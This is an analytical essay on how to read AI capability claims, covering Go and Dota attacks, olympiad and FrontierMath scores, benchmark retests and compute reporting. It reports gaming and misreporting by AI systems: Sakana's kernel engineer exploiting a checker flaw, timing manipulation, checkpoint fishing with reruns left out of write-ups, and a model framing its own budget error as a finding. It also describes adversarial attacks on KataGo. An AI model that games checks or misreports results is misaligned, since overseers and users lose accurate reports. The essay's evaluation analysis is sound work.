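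If Binder's count is right, AI solved 95 of the 300 listed problems. The companies can't have tried more than all 300, so they solved at least 32% of the listed problems they tried, regardless of how many other problems they attempted. That rules out the simplest version of the selection story, in which companies report a few lucky successes and leave out thousands of failures on equally famous problems. Binder also checked whether AI was mainly finding counterexamples, which some people had thought it was especially good at. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

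The 32% reflects what the whole field achieved over six months, combining the work of several companies and many mathematicians, who may have made dozens of attempts at each problem. A single run of a single model would do worse. Binder also acknowledges that several of the proofs may be flawed, although losing a few would barely change the overall result.

Binder's cost estimates are harder to interpret. For the nine solved problems with usable data, excluding outliers such as Navier–Stokes, finding the solution cost about $110 on average. Writing a proof in Lean cost more, about $940 on average over 49 problems. Navier–Stokes, at $2.7 million, cost roughly 24,000 times as much as the average solution, so an estimate of the price of AI mathematics based on that headline alone would be far too high.

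The $110 covers only successful attempts for which someone released enough information. If a system solves 2% of the problems it tries and every attempt costs $110, each solution costs $5,500 including the failures. At a 32% success rate, each would cost about $340. Binder describes the estimates as highly uncertain because the companies publish so little, and not knowing the number of attempts adds to that uncertainty.

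Even if outsiders knew exactly what the three famous proofs cost, they would not know whether they could have obtained them themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic used internal models for all three, and nobody else could rent those models when the proofs were announced. A mathematician with a few hundred dollars and a public model might still solve some of the problems on Binder's list, but the unit distance, Navier–Stokes and Riemann results can't show how many.

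## What does success on a narrow class of problems show about wider ability?

Developers announce success on a class of problems, such as a game or a school competition, more often than on a single problem, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. Readers treat success on the class as evidence of wider ability, such as skill in strategy or mathematics.

Suppose the tested class makes up a share w of the tasks a reader cares about. If a system solves a share s of the tested class and an unknown share u of everything else, its overall success rate is

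ws + (1 − w)u

If a narrow class makes up 60% of a wider set of problems and a system solves 90% of that class, its success rate on the whole set could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of the other problems it solves. Running more tests on the same class gives a better estimate of the 90% figure but doesn't measure the success rate on the other problems.

Testers and developers can restrict a problem class in several ways, and each leaves something different untested.

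| Restriction | Example | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler rules | A video game with most of its characters removed | Play with the missing characters |
| Only answers that a machine can check | A mathematics contest marked on the final number | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Inputs that people have translated | Olympiad problems that experts rewrite in a formal language | Understanding the problem as written |
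| Tests from the same source as the training data | A program that learns by playing copies of itself | Opponents who play differently |

Three cases from 2019 to 2026 show how differently these restrictions can turn out.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five, an AI system, learned the game by playing against itself over ten months. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil.

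The match used a reduced version of the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the system could play only 17 of the 117 heroes and that the game excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, not the trained network, determined the order in which heroes bought items. The system also received the state of the game as numbers, so it did not have to read a screen.

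Only about one in 4.6 billion possible selections of ten different heroes for a match consists entirely of those 17. The restriction mattered less than that figure suggests, because much of what a player learns with one hero is useful with another. Berner and colleagues compared early training with different numbers of heroes and found that progress was about 20% slower with 80 heroes than with 17. They thought a full training run would show a similar delay, but warned that it might grow later.

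An actual attempt to add heroes went less well. OpenAI (2019) reported that several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes brought the system to about the 95th percentile of human players with that larger pool. That is well below professional level, and the system was improving too slowly to catch up before the match. OpenAI had not worked out why progress was slow. This is better evidence than the early-training comparison because it concerns the skill level in the headline claim. The win over OG made it likely that the same method could eventually master more heroes, but OpenAI never showed that it could.

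Five days after the match, OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days to see whether anyone could exploit it. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher, had predicted that someone would find an unorthodox strategy it handled badly. OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, sometimes before play had properly begun, and Berner and colleagues counted these as wins. Excluding the abandoned games, the win rate is 99.0%.

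Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human victories, and one of them won ten games in a row, according to ONE Esports. If a team had a 1% chance of winning each game, it would win ten in a row about once in 10^20 tries, so this team had found a method. Its players split up to attack along separate paths and avoided the group fights that OpenAI Five relied on heavily. They stopped the other side's computer-controlled soldiers from reaching their base, which made their buildings much harder to destroy. They also used invisibility, which the system had not learned to deal with, to escape ambushes and attack buildings.

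GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI as saying that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots. That seems fair, since the 115 players who beat it were mostly very highly ranked. But a method that is hard to carry out can still work every time. All 42 losses happened within the reduced game, so the missing heroes did not cause them, and a complete list of the restrictions would not have revealed this weakness.

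### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays the full game on a normal board, but its results still need a less obvious qualification. It learned by playing against itself, so almost all its training games were against opponents with the same style of play.

The Go program KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search that looks ahead from the current position. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, so more visits require more inference compute. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

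Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, learned only from its own turns, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. With a simple rule limiting when KataGo could pass, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. So the researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped chain of stones, then surrounds the chain and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most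 of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The new attacker took about 14% as much computation to train as KataGo. It beats KataGo, which beats top professionals, but it is not good at Go. *Human games*, the team's collection of game records, includes two in which Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it comfortably.

Extra search helped KataGo, but not enough. The table also includes results against later, defended versions.

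| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No search | 100% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
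| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Against the 2022 version of KataGo, the attacker's odds of winning roughly halved with each tenfold increase in search. If that continued, KataGo would need five more tenfold increases beyond 10 million visits to hold the attacker to a 5% chance of winning. Ten million visits already take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so each move would then take over ten years. This is a rough extrapolation, since the results at 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each, but it shows why Wang and colleagues concluded that search is not a practical defence.

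People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points left to win. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. But people still struggle against KataGo's ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but he had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

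### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended versions, and it began winning again with a slightly different form of the same attack.

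*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence further and tried two others. KataGo had trained on ring positions for about another year, but new attackers still beat it. One found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search.

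For their next defence, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but lost 42% of games to the last one even with 65,536 visits. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The new program reached top human level but had the same weakness.

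The win rates in the table depend on how well each attacker was trained as well as on KataGo, so they are not a clean measure of progress. The rise from 27% to 56% between December 2023 and May 2024 came with a new attacker, so it does not mean that KataGo got worse. The defences made attacks harder. One attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help. Even so, every defence failed against at least one new attacker, which in most cases won with another variant of the ring.

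Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that meets only copies of itself rarely sees these rings, and it may learn a way of judging whether a group is safe that fails on them but works for almost every other shape. Beginners can learn the right response from a short explanation, whereas KataGo learned to handle the particular rings in its training games without learning the general rule.

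### The mathematical olympiad, 2024–2026

In 2024, Google DeepMind tried that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. Scientific American reported that AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, and that AlphaProof solved a problem that only five human contestants had solved.

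According to Google DeepMind (2024), people first translated the problems into formal language. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for the others, while the students had nine hours. A sceptic could reasonably have concluded that AI could do olympiad mathematics only if experts prepared the problems and a proof checker guided the search.

Results from the following spring seemed to support the sceptic. By then, language models were matching top students in contests that mark only the final numerical answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release and asked for full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. Former olympiad contestants and others with similar experience marked each model's six proofs out of 42 points. The first six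 models they marked all averaged 2 points or fewer.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas students usually know when they haven't. They often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued, or called a crucial step trivial. One model correctly worked out that the answer to a problem was all even numbers, then gave its final answer as just "2". Petrov and colleagues trace this to training that rewards models for putting a single final answer in a box. Marking by language models would have hidden much of the failure, since OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human markers.

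These models had trained on problems whose answers a machine can check, and their skill did not carry over well to proofs. Petrov and colleagues suggested that the usual training methods might not be enough for such rigorous work.

Four months later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 points. Google DeepMind (2025) says that its Gemini model worked from the official problem text to a finished proof in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Two of the main restrictions from 2024 therefore no longer applied a year later. However, the public still could not buy this ability, and the problem set was unusually easy apart from one problem.

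In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, with the first. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) reports that Huawei used an agent built specially for competitions. Huawei's score alone is therefore weak evidence about general models. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers had marked its answers and that the rules forbade human help during the test.

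The problems do not seem to have been much easier for the best students. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores, compared with five the year before. It also says that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other AI systems and reported a perfect 42 points for each. If his marking was sound, perfect scores no longer required a specialised agent. But he announced the results on LinkedIn, and marking proofs takes expertise, so they deserve less weight than the official ones. None of these accounts gives the compute used.

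By then AI systems had also begun to solve research problems, a much wider class than olympiad questions. The sceptic of 2024 described the restrictions accurately but wrongly expected them to last.

### What could have told the cases apart beforehand?

The difference comes partly from what people tested. An olympiad committee writes problems without any particular AI system in mind, so the score estimates average ability on new problems of that kind. Wang and colleagues searched for the opponent against which KataGo would do worst. A program that wins 1,000 games in a row probably loses fewer than 0.3% of games against similar opponents, but that record sets no upper bound on how often it would lose to someone who had studied its weaknesses.

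KataGo can be strong on average and still be vulnerable to the ring attack, and a language model with a perfect olympiad score could still have a similar weakness. Irrelevant statements have made strong models miscount two pieces of fruit. Average performance matters more to a student who wants help with homework, while worst-case performance matters more to a bank that expects attackers.

The source of a restriction can also suggest whether a later system will overcome it. In 2024 the human translators did their work before the reasoning began, and language models already handled ordinary text well, so it was plausible that a later system could do without the translators. KataGo's restriction came from its training games, and more games of the same kind would contain very few rings. But this is easier to judge in hindsight. OpenAI Five seemed to need only a little more training to play the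 missing heroes, yet the attempt with 25 heroes fell short of professional level.

A more practical test is whether improvement carries over to fresh cases. KataGo's repairs stopped the old attack but failed against variants that a human beginner would treat as the same thing. In mathematics, there were early signs that improvement did carry over. Petrov and colleagues later added newer models to their study, and four of these averaged between 8.0 and 12.6 points, while the first six had scored at most 2. This was a large improvement between generations only months apart, but it was not conclusive, because most of the points came from the two easiest problems, and the problems had been public for a while when some of these models came out. Still, the change between generations was a better guide to July's results than the low scores were.

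The budgets in that study were weaker evidence. Most models' proofs cost little, about 26 cents each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a dollar for o3, so the results could not show what a developer might achieve with far more compute. But in one comparison, a better model mattered far more than a larger budget. OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2 points at about $9.50 per proof, while the May version of DeepSeek R1 averaged 12.6 at about four cents.

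When judging worst-case weaknesses, it is most useful to know how hard people have looked for them. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised with it and used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they trained a program to find them. In its public test, OpenAI Five faced thousands of teams who were trying to beat it and shared what they learned. The first human victory came after 459 games, about six hours into the test.

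## Which headline results shrank when others tested them?

Outsiders exposed the weaknesses of KataGo and OpenAI Five by playing against them. Other testers have rerun the evaluations behind announced results, or given the same models new tasks, and several well-known scores came out much lower. Readers need to know why a score fell, because a lower second score doesn't prove that the first was false.

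### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI reported on 20 December 2024 that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Earlier models had solved about 2%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the version of o3 that went on sale and published its findings on 18 April 2025. That version solved about 10%, roughly three fifths less than OpenAI had reported.

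The problems, the model and the compute all changed between the two tests. The effect of changing the problems is the easiest to bound. OpenAI's score came from a set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later private set, which has 290 according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 right answers. If the larger set kept the old problems and the December model failed every new one, it would still have scored about 16%, so the new problems alone can't explain a fall to 10%.

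*OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) notes that OpenAI described the released o3 as "tuned for speed". OpenAI had also given the December version an unusually large amount of compute. These two differences probably explain most of the rest of the FrontierMath gap. Separating their effects would require running the December model at an ordinary compute budget, and OpenAI never sold that model. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, making far fewer attempts lowered the December model's score by much less than the gap between it and the released model, so the change of model may have mattered on FrontierMath too.

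Some people suspected a leak because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, a fact that became widely known only on the day of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. That access is a good reason to want an outside test, but the April result is mild evidence against simple memorisation. A model needs little compute to reproduce a memorised answer, so a memorised score should have dropped less than this one did when the compute budget was reduced. The evidence is only mild because the released model may have been trained differently.

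By late 2026 the argument over the 25% claim had little practical importance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and Latent Space gives 97.6%. Tier 4 has 50 problems, so the model missed about one. The December claim overstated what customers could get four months later, but it was a fair indication of how the technology would improve.

### Sakana AI and the faulty checker

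In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write and optimize kernels, the small programs that do an AI model's arithmetic on graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported the company's headline claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard AI library.

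The company's own paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported matching or beating PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. Only certain operations ran 50 times faster or more, so the headline described the best results rather than typical ones.

When users tried the kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Sakana admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the testing code that let it skip the correctness check in a number of cases. Import AI (2025) compared this to a student marking their own homework. In a Nikkei Asia interview summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha said that preliminary results pointed to gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which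 is a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times.

*EvoEngineer* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the kernels Sakana released for the simplest level of tasks. It also rebuilt Sakana's system from its description and ran it with the exploit closed.

| | Median speed-up | Tasks faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's report | 1.13 times | 63 |
| Released kernels, retested | 0.82 times | 22 |
| Rebuilt system, exploit closed | 1.10 times | 49 |

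The released kernels were typically slower than the code they were meant to replace, but the method, when rebuilt, worked almost as well as Sakana's median had suggested. Guo and colleagues warn that the first row is not strictly comparable, because Sakana never published the testing script it used. The newer language models that Guo and colleagues used in their main experiments may also have improved the rebuilt system's results. Even with these caveats, the scandal over the kernels was not a good reason to dismiss the method.

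A small flaw in a checker can do this much damage because the system keeps the fastest program it finds. Sakana's system tried up to 45 candidates per task. If 1% of candidates exploit the checker, the chance that a task has at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^45, or 36%. With 450 candidates, it is 99%. A program that skips the work will usually appear to be the fastest, so extra compute makes the result less trustworthy when a system picks the best-scoring answer. When a system submits the first accepted answer instead, a faulty checker only limits the gain from extra attempts.

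Sakana's researchers later studied the problem themselves in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer system on 200 of the same benchmark's tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with loopholes. Some of the kernels that passed the benchmark's checks had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Another team's system, described in *CUDA-L1* (2025), manipulated the timing, which produced a reported speed-up of 18 times when the real speed had not changed.

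Better checks catch many of these tricks, but systems keep producing them. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for exploiting the test. The most common trick was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the result afterwards.

### Problems the model may have seen before

A score can also shrink because the original test's questions were in the model's training data. People post benchmark problems and solutions online, and developers train on text from the web, so a model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Testers check for this by writing new questions of the same kind or by changing the names and numbers in old ones.

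For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 1,000 new word problems to match GSM8K, a popular school-level set. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more. Leaked GSM8K problems had inflated some scores, but the leading models of the time lost very little because they could also solve new problems of this kind.

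*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned GSM8K questions into templates. Most models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark, for example that five of the kiwis in a question were smaller than average, reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

Both results could mean that the models had memorised patterns and could not reason, as many readers concluded, but the scores may also have fallen because the questions were harder. Larger numbers make the arithmetic more difficult, and an irrelevant remark could mislead a model that had never seen GSM8K. Adding the same kind of remark to newly written questions could separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell just as far, familiarity would not be the reason.

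### From benchmarks to real work

A model can earn its benchmark score legitimately and still fall short on real work. Epoch AI tests this with its own office tasks, such as data analysis, graphic design and planning research, and marks the output against the standard it expects of employees. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the marking criteria. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

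GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Hong (2026) describes the next round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It covered six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. This mismatch may arise partly because the index averages scores from different fields. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software.

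"None on any task" covers only the tasks Epoch AI kept in the test. Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models master them will always consist mostly of tasks they fail. The result is good evidence about the remaining tasks, but it doesn't show what share of an office's work AI can do.

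### AI research as a test

By 2025, AI-written papers had begun to pass peer review. One of three manuscripts from another Sakana system scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop, and a system called Zochi had a paper accepted at a major conference. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that this is weak evidence. A developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, and reviewers often disagree. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that repeating the review process would lead to about half of the accepted papers being rejected.

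In a stricter test, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a table of data has changed in ways that make a model unreliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and separate GPU credits. An author of each original paper then marked the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

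The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, but they failed at deciding what to do next. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents tested them on small or artificial data, gave up on them quickly and wrote up the negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget alone would not have prevented the rejections.

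Epoch AI tested models' research ability by measuring a gain instead of relying on reviewers' judgement. In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a model. Their results were compared with the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that gain, but its method made training much slower. At similar running times, and excluding gains from luck, Sol achieved 15%. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively nothing, according to Owen's full report.

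Both models claimed more than that. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which Fable 5's own notes described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". When several runs are equally good, random noise makes the best one look better than it is. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. As with the kernels, the reported number was higher because the system could influence how it was measured.

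Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding that method from memory, without naming it. Someone who didn't know about the training data could have thought the model invented it. Astra still did not match the original result, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

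| Cause of the lower score | Example | How to check for it | What happens to the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower budget | o3 on FrontierMath, in part | Run one model at several budgets | It stands, for users who can pay for that budget |
| Different model | o3 on FrontierMath, in part | Run both versions with the same budget and tasks | It stands, for the version tested |
| Leaked or familiar problems | Some models on GSM8K | Write new problems of equal difficulty | It overstates ability on new problems |
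| Faulty checker | Sakana's kernels | Recheck the saved answers with stricter tests | Some of the successes were not real |
| Different task | Benchmarks and office work | Compare what the two tasks require | It stands, for its own problem class |

Only leaks and faulty checkers make the first score wrong as a measure of the ability it was supposed to test. With the other causes, both scores can be correct, and the mistake is to assume that one holds under the other's conditions. For example, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect FrontierMath result doesn't contradict its 65% on Epoch AI's office tasks.

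Regrading saved answers is usually the easiest check because it doesn't require running the model again. Guo and colleagues could do this because Sakana had published its kernels. OpenAI didn't publish o3's December answers, so outsiders had to test a different model and argue about the difference between the two models.

### When the retest is wrong

Retests can have the same weaknesses as the claims they check. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of classic puzzles and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the study had counted it as a failure when models didn't solve them.

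Lawsen also blamed the token limit for failures on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. A stack of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, writing them all out would take 330,000 tokens, about five times the models' 64,000-token limit. No model could have passed by listing every move, even if it could solve the puzzle.

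The reply explained only part of the collapse. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river crossings, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, which takes 255 moves and fits easily within the limit. The original study had therefore found a real weakness on the Tower of Hanoi, but its river-crossing result came from a testing error.

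The scaffold can also spoil a retest. Kirgis and colleagues first tried GPT-5.3 Codex in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and found that the model couldn't use it effectively. If they had stopped there, they would have published a low score that mostly reflected the mismatch between model and scaffold. In their main runs with Opus 4.8, a bug forced the scaffold to restart one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's working memory.

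Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same faults, which makes the scaffold a less likely explanation for the failures. But the study covers only two questions, and the markers knew an AI had written the papers. The team also discloses that some of its members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

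According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch AI's test, the model's 2% score shows what a customer could get from it, but may be a poor guide to what Anthropic's own researchers can do with an unrestricted version. A low token cap can also hide ability, as it did in AISI's security tests, so a retest with a tight cap could appear to refute a sound claim.

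AI agents can fail at whole research projects and still have a large effect on research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November assessment in which METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, but it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work on research and development. People at Anthropic can choose the questions and drop the bad ideas themselves, and leave the AI to do the kind of engineering that the agents in the rejected papers completed without help.

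## How should compute be reported with a score?

The argument over o3's FrontierMath score would have been easier to settle if OpenAI had published the December model's results at several compute budgets. Researchers have been asking for something like this since before language models became agents. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) examined the compute used to develop a model, mostly to try out different settings. A team that tries 100 settings and reports the best one will usually beat a team that tries five, even if its method is no better. The paper proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of settings tried. It also identified published comparisons whose conclusions would have changed with more or less computation.

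Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues applied the idea to agents in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They warned that anyone who cares only about accuracy can keep raising it by spending more. In a passage that METR quotes, they give the example of DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, whose accuracy rose from almost 0% on its first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. They wanted testers to plot accuracy against cost in dollars, so readers could see when an elaborate agent was no better than a simple one that retried.

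Kapoor and colleagues worried that large compute budgets make a system look better than it is. More recent proposals mostly come from people with the opposite worry, that small budgets hide what a system can do. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that single-number benchmarks obscure both capability and trends that matter for safety. He also proposed publishing curves of performance against compute. Such curves address both worries because they show how a system performs at both low and high compute.

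McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report scores over a range of compute budgets and, where they can, say whether the extra compute let the model solve new tasks or only made success more reliable. They also recommend that testers publish and justify choices such as repeated submissions, feedback, and the split between long and parallel attempts. For tracking progress, they recommend comparing models under the same rules and over the same wide range of budgets. AISI says it now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks.

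Some leaderboards, such as ARC Prize's, already plot each system's score against its cost per task. ARC Prize's chart connects each model's points at different reasoning levels and includes contest entries, which get $50 of computing for 120 tasks. But it shows only the settings that a company offers, so a model's line can end while its score is still rising. In mid-2026 the leaderboard also still had its $10,000 limit, which would have hidden both of GPT-6 Astra's September results on ARC-AGI-3.

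### Two systems, several rankings

A headline has no room for a curve of score against compute, so people reduce it to one number. Suppose testers run two systems on 100 tasks at different compute budgets, and pay skilled people to try the same tasks.

| Spending per task | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30% | 50% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| System B | 5% | 25% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
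| Skilled people | 0% | 10% | 55% | 80% | 100% |

Which system is better depends on how the testers summarise these results.

| Measure | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $10 per task | 50% | 25% | A |
| Score at $1,000 per task | 55% | 80% | B |
| Spending needed to score 50% | $10 | Between $10 and $100 | A |
| Spending needed to score 60% | Never gets there | $100 | B |
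| Lowest cost per success | $3.33 | $20 | A |
| Expenditure horizon | $100 | $1,000 | B |

Most published results give the score a system reaches with a fixed amount of compute, so testers could determine which system scores highest by choosing that amount. Reporting the compute needed to reach a fixed score is more useful for tracking changes in how much compute an existing ability takes, but it gives no figure for a system that never reaches that score.

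The cost per success that Irregular suggested for security tests also has a more formal version. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a single problem. If one attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, the expected number of attempts before the first success is 1/R, so

cost-of-pass = C / R

The table applies this to the whole set. At $1 per task, running system A on all 100 tasks costs $100 and solves 30 of them, an average of $3.33 per solved task. That average doesn't show that A never solves 45 of the tasks at any budget, so its cost-of-pass on those is infinite.

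Erol and colleagues avoid the infinities by letting a human expert take over. For each problem, they use whichever is cheaper, the model or a person who can reliably solve it. A similar calculation reverses the ranking of the two invented systems. Suppose a buyer needs all 100 tasks done and pays a person $10,000 for each one that the system fails. The cheapest plan in the table for A is to spend $100 per task, for an average cost of $100 + 45% × $10,000 = $4,600. For B, it is to spend $1,000 per task, for an average of $1,000 + 20% × $10,000 = $3,000. B therefore does the whole job for about a third less than A, even though its successes looked six times as expensive.

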